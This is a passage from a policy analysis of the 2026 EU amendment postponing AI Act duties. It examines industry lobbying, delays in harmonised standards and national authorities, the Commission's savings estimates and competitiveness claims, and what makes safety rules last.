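A law can match a lobbying request without having resulted from it. In the same paper, Meta objected that the Council's draft ban on AI that makes fake nudes was too broad, and preferred Parliament's version, which exempted companies with effective safety measures. The final law exempts companies with adequate safeguards, and under a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, they may still develop the underlying capabilities, which Meta had also wanted. But Parliament wrote its version before Meta endorsed it in the paper, so the paper cannot have produced that wording,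 although Meta may have lobbied for it earlier.

Other industries gained from changes that the technology companies had less reason to want. For example, lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, which the Commission had not proposed. They justified this by the overlap between the Act and machinery law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The change mainly helps companies that build machines, so lobbying by European manufacturers could explain it more plausibly than a campaign by Meta or Google.

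The GDPR's history also suggests that lobbying alone doesn't change rules. Companies complained about the regulation for years, yet its duties stayed the same for more than nine years. Rising lobbying budgets may have helped end that stability, but so may the Commission's new focus on competitiveness, which made it more receptive to long-standing requests.

### What research on influence finds

Regulatory capture is the extreme form of influence, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

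Much of the research on what happens after a law passes comes from the United States, where agencies must consider public comments before they turn broad laws into detailed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later studies with more data, by Susan Yackee and others, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, influence final rules more than others.

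Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups. Love explains this as a way to protect a rule against lawsuits. An official's reference to "stakeholder input" is therefore weak evidence that the stakeholders got what they asked for. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter similarly argues that a rule can suit an industry without the industry having captured the regulator.

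These findings apply only partly to Europe. American agencies write rules under a law that stays the same, whereas the Omnibus changed the law itself and needed votes in Parliament, so party politics matters more in Europe. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of EU privacy lobbying, cites a civil-society group's count of amendments in which left-wing and Green members mostly proposed to strengthen privacy protections and the other parties mostly proposed to weaken them. An election can therefore weaken a privacy law even if lobbyists do nothing new. Companies also adapt to election results. Meta met members of the groups furthest to the right once in the previous parliamentary term and 38 times in the current one by January 2026, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

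Companies can also have influence without asking for any particular change. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) coded six US Senate hearings for common assumptions about AI, looking for ones that present the industry's interests as the public's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies shape the evidence itself through their close ties to academic research, and that industries facing regulation have often used calls for more evidence to delay it. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* reports that a US campaign network backed by the AI industry raised $125 million between August and December 2025. The network has opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who co-wrote one of the first state AI safety laws. Comparing lobby papers with legal texts would miss all of this, so it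 could understate as well as overstate the industry's influence.

### Does industry supply knowledge that regulators lack?

Companies describe lobbying as a way to tell lawmakers how a rule would work in practice. Meta, for example, states in the German register that it lobbies to offer a practical industry perspective on the effects of proposed laws. DigitalEurope (2026) rejects campaigners' description of it as a voice for large technology firms. It says that these firms are a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote, and that its work on the Omnibus mostly concerned industries such as machinery, health technology and energy. It also says its GDPR proposals clarify existing concepts and remove no core safeguards. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply when a non-profit invited them to respond, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology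 companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

The argument has some force. A robot maker knows better than any official where two sets of safety checks repeat each other. Regulators seem to value this kind of detail. In a survey of 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Businesses do not always supply evidence, though. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government consultations and proposed rules about AI. They used a language model to extract every cited source and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand. After controlling for comment length, they found that universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations each cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and that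 universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

Counting citations misses some of what companies know. A firm can describe its own testing or costs without citing anything, and that may be more useful to a regulator than several published papers. Trade associations also did much better on this measure than single firms, so businesses may leave the documented arguments to them. But officials cannot easily check an unsourced claim about costs, and a company that wants a lighter rule has a reason to exaggerate.

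An impact assessment is the natural place to check such claims, but the Commission did not carry one out for the Omnibus. When lawmakers softened the AI literacy duty, they cited stakeholders' experience and unspecified "data" on the burden for smaller firms. Companies may well have been right about that burden, but the law's recitals contain no figures to judge it by.

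## Did missing standards and authorities force the delay?

Missing standards and authorities gave lawmakers a real reason to move the August 2026 date, but not to postpone as much as they did. On the original start date, there was no standard that companies could follow to be presumed compliant. In mid-June, only nine of the 27 EU governments had named both kinds of authority that the AI Act requires. But the Commission had decided not to write a substitute for the standards, and some of the postponed duties never depended on them.

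Lawmakers explained the delay in recitals 2 and 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time. Lawmakers concluded that this put the rules' effective start at risk and could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. They did not estimate those costs. The Commission, which proposed the delay, was itself responsible for the common specifications and guidance, so it had helped create the need for the delay.

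### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 they reported significant delays. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen of its officials reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that by April the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026.

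The Commission replaced its standardisation request on 23 June 2025. Article 1 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets the new deadline at 31 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service also gives August 2025, but slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for national officials, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026.

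The Commission therefore allowed ten weeks for work that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had already said would run into 2026, so they had almost no chance of meeting the deadline. Slow paperwork may explain the short deadline, since the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) is dated 14 January, when an August deadline would have left more than seven months.

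CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in October 2025, thirteen months after first reporting delays. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, when anyone interested can comment, the national members would skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that JTC 21 would then deal with any comments in the standard's next version. If a critic pointed out that a test for bias missed disabled applicants, for example, companies might use the flawed test until that version appeared.

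CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the high-risk duties were originally due. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A maker of hiring software can use it to organise its checks but still has no cited standard for measuring the software's accuracy.

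### Why the work took so long

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the standards have to work together as one system. JTC 21's secretariat told national officials that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on the content, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

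The secretariat also mentioned "substantive technical discussions", which probably refers to disagreements. The Commission said it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with "challenges being faced within JTC 21". Neither explained who disagreed about what, and the committee does not publish its minutes.

Fundamental rights made the standards harder to write. The standards have to reduce risks to people's rights as well as their health and safety, and the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on rights and data protection. Engineers can specify how much weight a lift cable must hold, but to write a similar rule for a CV screener, they would have to agree on how to measure unfair treatment of older applicants and how much of a difference in results is acceptable. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no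 room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to achieve while people still dispute these questions.

The committee could not just copy an existing international standard either. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty, finding that it used "risk" in a different sense and had a different overall objective. Accepting it would have saved time, but companies could then have claimed a presumption of conformity without doing what the Act requires.

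The experts also started work from a proposal that lawmakers were still changing. The Commission updated its request almost eleven months after the Act entered into force. This probably explains only part of the delay, because the new request kept the same list of standards and technical scope, and starting early gave the experts more time.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

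The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official figures on whom the experts represented. JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. But the Commission cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. A consultant who counts as independent could be working for a technology company, and a headcount does not measure influence. But there is some other evidence that large companies do not control the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and trade unions lead the inclusiveness group.

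Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews their work meaningfully before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press them to be more open.

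The complaint is also relevant to the delay because the industry that asked for a postponement helps write the standards whose lateness justified it. Companies that want a presumption of conformity have a reason to finish the standards, and nothing in the case suggests that anyone deliberately slowed the work, but outsiders cannot check this without minutes or affiliations.

### Which governments had named their authorities

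Each government had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority, which approves outside assessors, and a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* that in late July the Commission urged governments to hurry and sent them a template for judging whether their authorities had enough resources. Germany was among the countries that missed the deadline, according to Kroet (2025). The table combines counts from *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, the European Parliamentary Research Service and the Future of Life Institute.

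| Date | Progress among the 27 member states |
|---|---|
| A week before the August 2025 deadline | Most were behind schedule |
| March 2026 | 8 appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 had named both authorities; 12 had named one or announced plans; 6 had named none |

The March figure is not directly comparable with the others because it counts contact points, not both authorities. By the June count, more than ten months after their deadline, two-thirds of governments still had not finished.

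The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a government that fails to name a market surveillance authority. In an open letter published by EDRi in September 2025, 31 civil-society groups accused the Commission of encouraging governments as they missed the deadline.

For the uses in Annex III other than biometrics, the missing authorities were a reason to expect weak enforcement at first, but they did not prevent companies from complying. Without a market surveillance authority, nobody inspects hiring software, but its maker can still test it, document it and train it on better data. Biometric systems are the exception because only they can need an outside assessor.

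Lawmakers accepted weak early enforcement elsewhere in the Act, since the bans and most of the transparency duties started on schedule despite the gaps.

The argument is stronger for AI in Annex I products, many of which need an outside assessor. If no authority has approved one, the manufacturer may be unable to sell its product legally. But the amendment itself partly solves this problem by allowing assessors already approved under product laws to assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period covers August 2027, when the Annex I duties were originally due to start, and ends in January 2028, about six months before the new start date.

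Governments had also chosen how quickly to act. Recruiting specialists takes time and money, and national data protection authorities were still short of technical staff years after the GDPR began to apply, but naming an authority is a much smaller task. When lawmakers postponed companies' duties because governments had missed their own deadline, they also removed some of the pressure on those governments to catch up.

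### Late guidance and a small AI Office

The original Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were due to start. Such guidelines matter even to a company willing to pay for its own experts. A firm that sells software for scheduling job interviews, for example, needs to know whether the high-risk rules cover its product before it spends money on compliance. Lawmakers later named late guidance as one of their reasons for the delay.

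The Commission also had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. Five months after that date, lawmakers dropped this requirement and asked instead for guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That gives a maker of hiring software three months to use them before its duties begin. Manufacturers of Annex I products get more time, because the Commission must publish guidelines for them by 1 August 2027, a year before their duties start.

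Other parts of the Act's governance were late too. The Advisory Forum, which brings together companies, civil society and other outside groups, did not yet exist when the Commission renewed its request for standards in June 2025. According to Uuk, it adopted its rules of procedure and elected its co-chairs only at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026.

The AI Office's small staff also limits how quickly the Commission can help companies. In February 2026, seven Commission officials were registered to follow JTC 21's work, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The Commission decided to review the standards itself instead of relying on outside consultants. It said that when it had used consultants for other standards, quality problems often emerged only after the standards bodies submitted their work. Earlier checks should prevent some late rejections,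 but they take officials' time away from other work.

Any large increase in the AI Office's staff may have to wait for the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in January 2028, a month after the Annex III duties begin. Lawmakers also gave the standards bodies more work by requiring the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and a product law. These new standards must build on AI standards that mostly do not exist yet.

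Money also affects who can help write standards. The Commission gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standardisation, and this has to cover all their work, not just AI. More funding might have brought in more people with expertise on rights, but the participants would still have had to reach agreement.

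### Could the Commission have filled the gap?

Companies can comply without a harmonised standard, but according to the blog adamleonsmith, doing so is more complex and costly. A bank with a large legal department could probably manage it for its credit-scoring system. A start-up with ten employees would find it much harder, and could face a fine if it misjudged what "appropriate" accuracy means. The official argument about costs is therefore plausible, particularly for small firms, even though lawmakers gave no estimate of those costs.

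The Commission could have reduced those costs by writing common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Article 41 allows this if the standards bodies miss their deadline and the Commission does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline by 1 September 2025. It is debatable whether waiting until late 2026 was reasonable, but that was clearly too late for duties due in August.

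In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to write common specifications. It valued the standards process because standards written that way reflect current technical knowledge and agreement between industry and other groups. It might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

This choice was defensible. Commission officials would have faced the same difficult questions about accuracy and fairness with fewer experts, and a poor specification could have given companies a presumption of conformity for weak safeguards. Starting a rival text might also have discouraged the volunteers on JTC 21.

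But the delay was still a choice, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models suggests that an alternative was feasible. The Code took just over nine months to draft. At that pace, a similar group starting on 1 September 2025 would have finished in early June 2026, two months before the high-risk duties were due. The comparison has limits, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity and applies to far fewer companies. However, the group could have started with the most urgent areas, such as risk management and data quality, and built on JTC 21's drafts.

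### Would a shorter or partial delay have been enough?

If the standards were the only reason for the delay, lawmakers could have estimated its length from the standards bodies' own timetable. Suppose every standard is ready at the end of 2026, as CEN and CENELEC planned. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286, and in November 2025 it had proposed giving providers of Annex III systems six months' notice once support was available:

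end of 2026 + 3 months + 6 months = end of September 2027

That is only two months before the date lawmakers chose. With the twelve months' notice proposed for Annex I products, the obligations for those products would start at the end of March 2028, four months before the new date. The delay was therefore roughly proportionate to the problem. A few spare months were prudent, given how often the standards had been delayed. Lawmakers could have cut the delay by a few months at most without abandoning their plan to wait for standards.

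The scope of the delay is harder to justify, because lawmakers also postponed the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. The Commission's request for standards covers the requirements for the systems, providers' quality management and the assessment of systems before sale, but not those duties. An employer can tell its workers that it is using a high-risk system, or assign a trained person to oversee it, without any standard from CEN or CENELEC.

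If employers' duties had started earlier, employers would have had to decide which of their systems were high-risk without the Commission's guidelines. The people overseeing those systems would also have needed clear instructions from providers, whose own duties had not begun. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for the duty to inform workers, which depends least on the provider.

Lawmakers could also have kept the original date but delayed the fines, as they did for general-purpose models in the original Act. Providers would have been legally required to do their best without standards, and authorities could have spent the first year advising them. Companies that took the duty seriously would have had higher costs than those that ignored it, and some companies might have faced lawsuits from customers or rejected applicants before anyone knew exactly what the law required.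 But the cut-off for exempting older systems would have stayed at August 2026, so systems first sold after that would not have gained a lasting exemption.

Lawmakers could have moved the start date and left that cut-off where it was. Providers of newer systems would have had the same extra time to prepare, but would then have had to comply. The missing standards explain why these providers needed more time, but not why some of them should never have to meet the requirements.

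The standards could still be late for the new dates. EN 18286 took about eight months to go from public enquiry to adoption, and another three to take legal effect. At that pace, a standard that enters public enquiry in December 2026 would be usable in November 2027, only weeks before the duties for hiring software begin.

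## Does the competitiveness argument hold up?

The competitiveness argument holds up only in a modest form. Companies gave the European Commission believable evidence that unclear rules and missing standards made it harder to prepare for the AI Act. But the Commission did not show that the Act holds back European firms, and more than half of the savings it estimated came from a change that lawmakers later weakened. The argument still had political force well beyond AI. In the same years, EU lawmakers also postponed rules on corporate sustainability and deforestation, whose main opponents were not large technology companies.

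### From weak growth to lighter rules

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the argument its best-known form in *The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the European Commission. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the Digital Omnibus, cites the report for the view that accumulated rules have sometimes harmed competitiveness. Some critics of the Omnibus accept this too. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technology strategist Berjon rejects many of the proposed changes to data law but agrees that European regulation has added complexity faster than value.

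The competitiveness argument against AI rules is that compliance costs money a firm could spend on its products, and that uncertainty about the rules makes firms hesitate to use AI at all, so European companies fall further behind American and Chinese ones. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that too much regulation was impeding industrial uses of AI, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. AI companies similarly cite competition from rivals when they loosen their own safety frameworks.

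The Commission wants to cut the administrative burden of all EU law by at least 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Administrative burden is the time and money that companies spend on tasks such as reporting and record-keeping. Meeting the target means cutting recurring costs by €37.5 billion. By the Commission's estimate, its AI Act proposal would have contributed only about 1% of this.

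### What a high-risk system costs

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would cost a company at most about €10,000 if it already followed standard business procedures. Some companies would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 to have their compliance verified. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Across the EU, it put the maximum cost to providers at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

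These forecasts were for a draft law, and lawmakers added duties before passing it. Commission staff acknowledged in November 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of what companies actually pay, because most of the Act did not yet apply. A bill of €17,500 could matter to a start-up that sells one CV-screening tool, though hardly to a large bank. The real figure could be much higher for a company that has to hire lawyers to find out whether the rules cover its product.

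### How the Commission calculated the savings

The largest figures for the savings have little to do with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) announced savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that covers data and cybersecurity rules as well as AI. It also advertised savings of €150 billion a year from "business wallets", a digital tool for dealing with authorities and other companies. That figure assumes that every company adopts one, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the package.

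The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million a year for the AI Act alone. The table shows how it reached that total and what lawmakers did with each change.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI literacy duty for companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Duty kept, with a lower aim |
| High-risk duties wait for standards | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Fixed delay instead |
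| AI Office supervises more systems | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Accepted, with more exceptions |
| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Accepted |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Registration kept, with fewer details |

The AI literacy duty accounts for between 51% and 75% of the total, and its figure is based on a guess. The Commission surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to meet parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. About 36% of those who answered the question put the extra cost of the duty at up to €10,000 a year, and another 17% at up to €50,000. Officials assumed an average of €1,000, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms would train their staff anyway. Those are sensible reasons for choosing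 a lower number, but they don't justify €1,000 in particular, and an average of €500 would have halved this part of the saving.

The estimate falls to between €74 million and €210 million a year if it excludes the two duties that lawmakers kept, although the weaker literacy duty may still save companies some money.

Most of what remains comes from the delay, and here the Commission may have underestimated. It asked the AI Pact companies how much more compliance would cost without standards. About 20% expected an increase of at least 80%, 13% an increase of 50% to 80%, and 27% an increase of 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Officials did not explain how they got from these answers to an average of 34%, but one calculation gives that result:

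0.20 × 80% + 0.13 × 65% + 0.27 × 35% ≈ 34%

This average uses the middle of each range and 80% for the top group, and it counts companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out would raise it to about 57%. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 or 30 respondents, and companies that want a delay have a reason to give high numbers.

The Commission also listed this saving as recurring, although it would end once the standards were ready. It left out both the ordinary compliance costs that providers avoid during the delay and the harm to people treated unfairly by badly tested systems in that time. The total is therefore too uncertain to support much of an argument either way.

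Even savings of €433 million would equal only about 0.05% of the €791 billion in value that the EU's information and communications industry added in 2022, and they would be spread over every industry that uses AI. Savings that small can't do much to close a gap with the United States. Any serious economic damage from the Act must come from effects these estimates don't measure, such as companies abandoning products or launching them elsewhere.

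### Does the Act reduce investment or the use of AI?

The Commission's case for the amendment relies mainly on what companies said in consultations and surveys, which is weak evidence about investment. A company can report an obstacle accurately without having cancelled any project because of it.

In a public consultation in spring 2025, AI developers most often named the lack of standards and guidance as an obstacle (62 replies), followed by uncertainty about which rules would apply to them (52). In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% reported uncertainty about the scope of the rules, but only 8% complained of bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures. When the Commission asked AI Pact companies what would help most, 72% chose a single platform for guidance and compliance tools.

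Companies were therefore asking mainly for clarity. Some of the Commission's strongest critics wanted much the same. AlgorithmWatch argues that the Commission should have helped companies apply the Act through guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening it. In the Commission's call for evidence, respondents from every group, including business, asked for targeted changes, not a major overhaul.

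The high-risk duties have never applied, so they can only have affected investment through companies' expectations. Uncertainty could have discouraged some investment. A bank planning in 2025 to use AI to decide who gets credit, for example, had to budget for rules that nobody had fully explained. EU banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). This suggests that they expected the duties to be burdensome, but it isn't evidence that they had been investing less.

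Data on AI use do not isolate the Act's effect either. Among EU companies with at least ten employees, 13.5% used AI, compared with 41% of large companies. The same law covers both groups, so much of this gap probably comes from differences in money and skills. Legal uncertainty could add to it, because small firms have fewer lawyers. But a comparison within the EU cannot show whether companies would use more AI without the Act.

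*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, names other likely causes of Europe's lag: barriers between national markets, barriers to investment, and the market power of a few large technology companies. Postponing the duties for hiring software removes none of these. It also penalises companies that prepared on time, since they spent money on compliance while competitors waited and may have to pay again to adjust to the amended rules.

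### What the Commission did not assess

The Commission published a staff document instead of an impact assessment, and the Jacques Delors Centre objects that this document adds up savings and ignores most costs. The Commission's own guidance tells officials to combine any estimate of savings with an assessment of indirect costs and lost benefits. On registration, for example, officials should have compared the €148,500 saving with the cost to authorities of finding unregistered systems. The estimate for AI literacy also leaves out what governments themselves would have spent on encouraging training.

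Commission staff acknowledged that postponing the high-risk rules could delay their benefits for fundamental rights, so the think tank goes slightly too far in writing that the Commission considered no negative impacts. Staff called the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might have proved unworkable or extremely costly. But they made this judgement in a single paragraph, without estimating how many people the delay might harm.

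The missing analysis could also create legal risk. EU law must be proportionate, meaning it goes no further than its aim requires. The Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but lawmakers need enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that the changes could face a legal challenge on this ground. The risk looks greater for the proposed GDPR changes, which would directly narrow people's rights, than for a postponement with a fixed end.

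Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission prepared other proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission skipped impact assessments because it considered these proposals urgent, but its rules do not define urgency. For the sustainability package, it gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment, although even its fast-track procedure allows 48. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the three cases in June.

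Anjinho's finding does not cover the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission prepared more carefully in some respects. It consulted the public and dated its supporting analysis the same day as the proposal. For the farm and sustainability packages, she found that the Commission had not sought a broad and balanced range of views.

The Commission has since promised to record and explain its reasons whenever it skips these steps. But in April 2026 it listed "political context" among the possible grounds for urgency, which Anjinho considers too vague. It also introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which make existing laws work better without significantly changing their aims. These initiatives may face different requirements. The Commission had described the AI amendment in very similar terms, so it could use this category to justify limited analysis the next time it reopens the Act.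 Anjinho said she could not judge the category until the Commission explained how it would work.

### Laws that technology companies did not lead the fight against

EU lawmakers postponed other major laws besides the AI Act, and the Commission proposed ten simplification packages in 2025, on subjects from the environment to defence. This makes pressure from technology companies a less obvious explanation for the AI Act's delay than if it had been the only law postponed.

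| Rules | Companies mainly affected | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability reporting | Large and listed companies in all industries | Two years for companies that had not yet started, agreed in April 2025 |
| Checks on human rights and environmental harm in supply chains | Very large companies in all industries | One year, agreed in April 2025 |
| Deforestation | Sellers of goods such as cocoa, coffee, beef and timber | One year, agreed in December 2024; another year, agreed in December 2025 |
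| High-risk AI | Companies that make or use such systems | 16 or 12 months, agreed in 2026 |

The Commission also proposed permanently narrowing some of these laws, for example by limiting sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €50 million in turnover, according to SDG News' *EU Ombudswoman Slams Commission’s Sustainability U-Turn* (2025). As with the AI Act, lawmakers quickly delayed the duties while they discussed what those duties should be.

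This pattern suggests that a general political shift explains part of what happened to the AI Act. Many conservative leaders thought that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had regulated too much in her first term, especially on the environment, and she made competitiveness her priority for the second. National leaders then called for simplification in March, June and October 2025. Under this pressure, the Commission would probably have looked for digital rules to relax even if technology companies had lobbied less.

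The comparison can't rule out lobbying, because other industries campaigned against the sustainability and deforestation rules. Readiness also mattered in those cases. In 2025 the Commission justified a further delay to the deforestation law partly by warning that its IT system might not handle the number of declarations expected. The political shift also explains why the Commission reopened the AI Act better than it explains which duties changed. Lawmakers who wanted to help business still left the general-purpose duties in place and added new bans.

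### Too much relief or too little reform

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry complains EU deregulation is too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far. Two groups of critics also doubt that the changes will make European companies more competitive, but for nearly opposite reasons.

The first group expects large foreign companies to benefit most. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that looser rules tend to strengthen whoever already dominates a market, and that large American companies have the lawyers to exploit any loophole. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, also warned the Commission against "creating new advantages for foreign tech incumbents".

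This objection is strongest for the data rules. A company that holds data on hundreds of millions of people gains more from a narrower definition of personal data than a start-up with a few thousand customers. The objection is weaker for the AI Act, because the delay also helps European banks, manufacturers and software firms, while the duties on the large American model developers remain. The exemption for older systems favours established companies over newcomers, but the established companies may well be European.

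In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint, that the AI Act is too demanding and that lawmakers postponed its problems instead of fixing them. For example, the same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, so a test that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. Manufacturers may also struggle to find assessors qualified under both the AI Act and the law that covers their product. The Good Lobby similarly argues that a delay does not fix rules that are too complicated to work as intended.

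Raposo is also unimpressed by the Act's regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief or similar incentive. She welcomes the new EU-level sandbox, which gives smaller firms priority, but doubts the authorities involved have settled how they will work together.

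Her criticism explains better than the savings estimates why a delay may do little for competitiveness. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs gains nothing from another 16 months of uncertainty. But she gives no figures for how much the Act's requirements cost Europe, and some of the problems she lists may shrink during the delay if the standards bodies finish their work. She also gives lawmakers too little credit for substantive changes, such as taking most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements.

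Raposo and the Jacques Delors Centre agree that unclear rules favour companies with the most money and lawyers. But the Centre wants the Commission to study the effects before it loosens any rules, while Raposo wants simpler obligations and more active support for innovation. Raposo's best example of good lawmaking in the amendment is the ban on AI made to create non-consensual sexual images, because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

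## What makes a safety rule last?

Safety rules tend to last when influential people or organisations would lose from weakening them, and when the companies they cover cannot change them alone. Three recent US state laws mostly fit this pattern. California's law on the most capable AI models requires little that large developers were not already doing. It has applied since January 2026, and state officials now want to go further. New York's legislature passed a stronger law, then narrowed it before it took effect. Colorado postponed a broad law on AI discrimination and replaced it before companies had to comply.

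### Who defends a rule after it passes

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major US reforms after Congress passed them. He found that lasting reforms break up the old alliance of officials and interest groups and give other people a stake in the new rules. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, it also closed the agency that had protected them from competition. Airlines that could not adapt merged or failed, and the survivors reorganised around the new rules. But after the 1986 tax reform, Congress kept passing tax bills the old way, and lobbyists won back many of the loopholes.

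A policy can change the politics around it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Paul Pierson described two mechanisms in 1993, in *When Effect Becomes Cause*. Policies give people resources and incentives. They also provide information that shapes how people see their interests. US Social Security did both. Pensioners got money worth defending and came to see themselves as a group, and they became the most politically active age group in the country.

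A rule that imposes costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits widely is harder to sustain. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), explain that public interest fades after such a law passes, while the firms that lost prepare to challenge it again. Each member of the public gains too little to organise. This problem is acute for AI safety rules, because a developer knows what an extra test costs, but the people whom the test saves from harm never find out.

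Such rules can still survive, as the US Clean Air Act did. Patashnik and Zelizer say this usually happens because the law strengthens institutions that favour the common interest, or because it creates paid work for people who want to keep it. The GDPR may be an example, since it created jobs for thousands of data protection officers and lawyers, and gave campaign groups such as noyb a law to use.

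Patashnik and Zelizer also cite research finding that US laws passed against more opposition are more likely to be amended later, and that spending programmes are more likely to end after the party balance in Congress changes. The AI Act fits only the second finding. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46, yet lawmakers amended it two years later, after an election had moved Parliament to the right.

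### When a promise is credible

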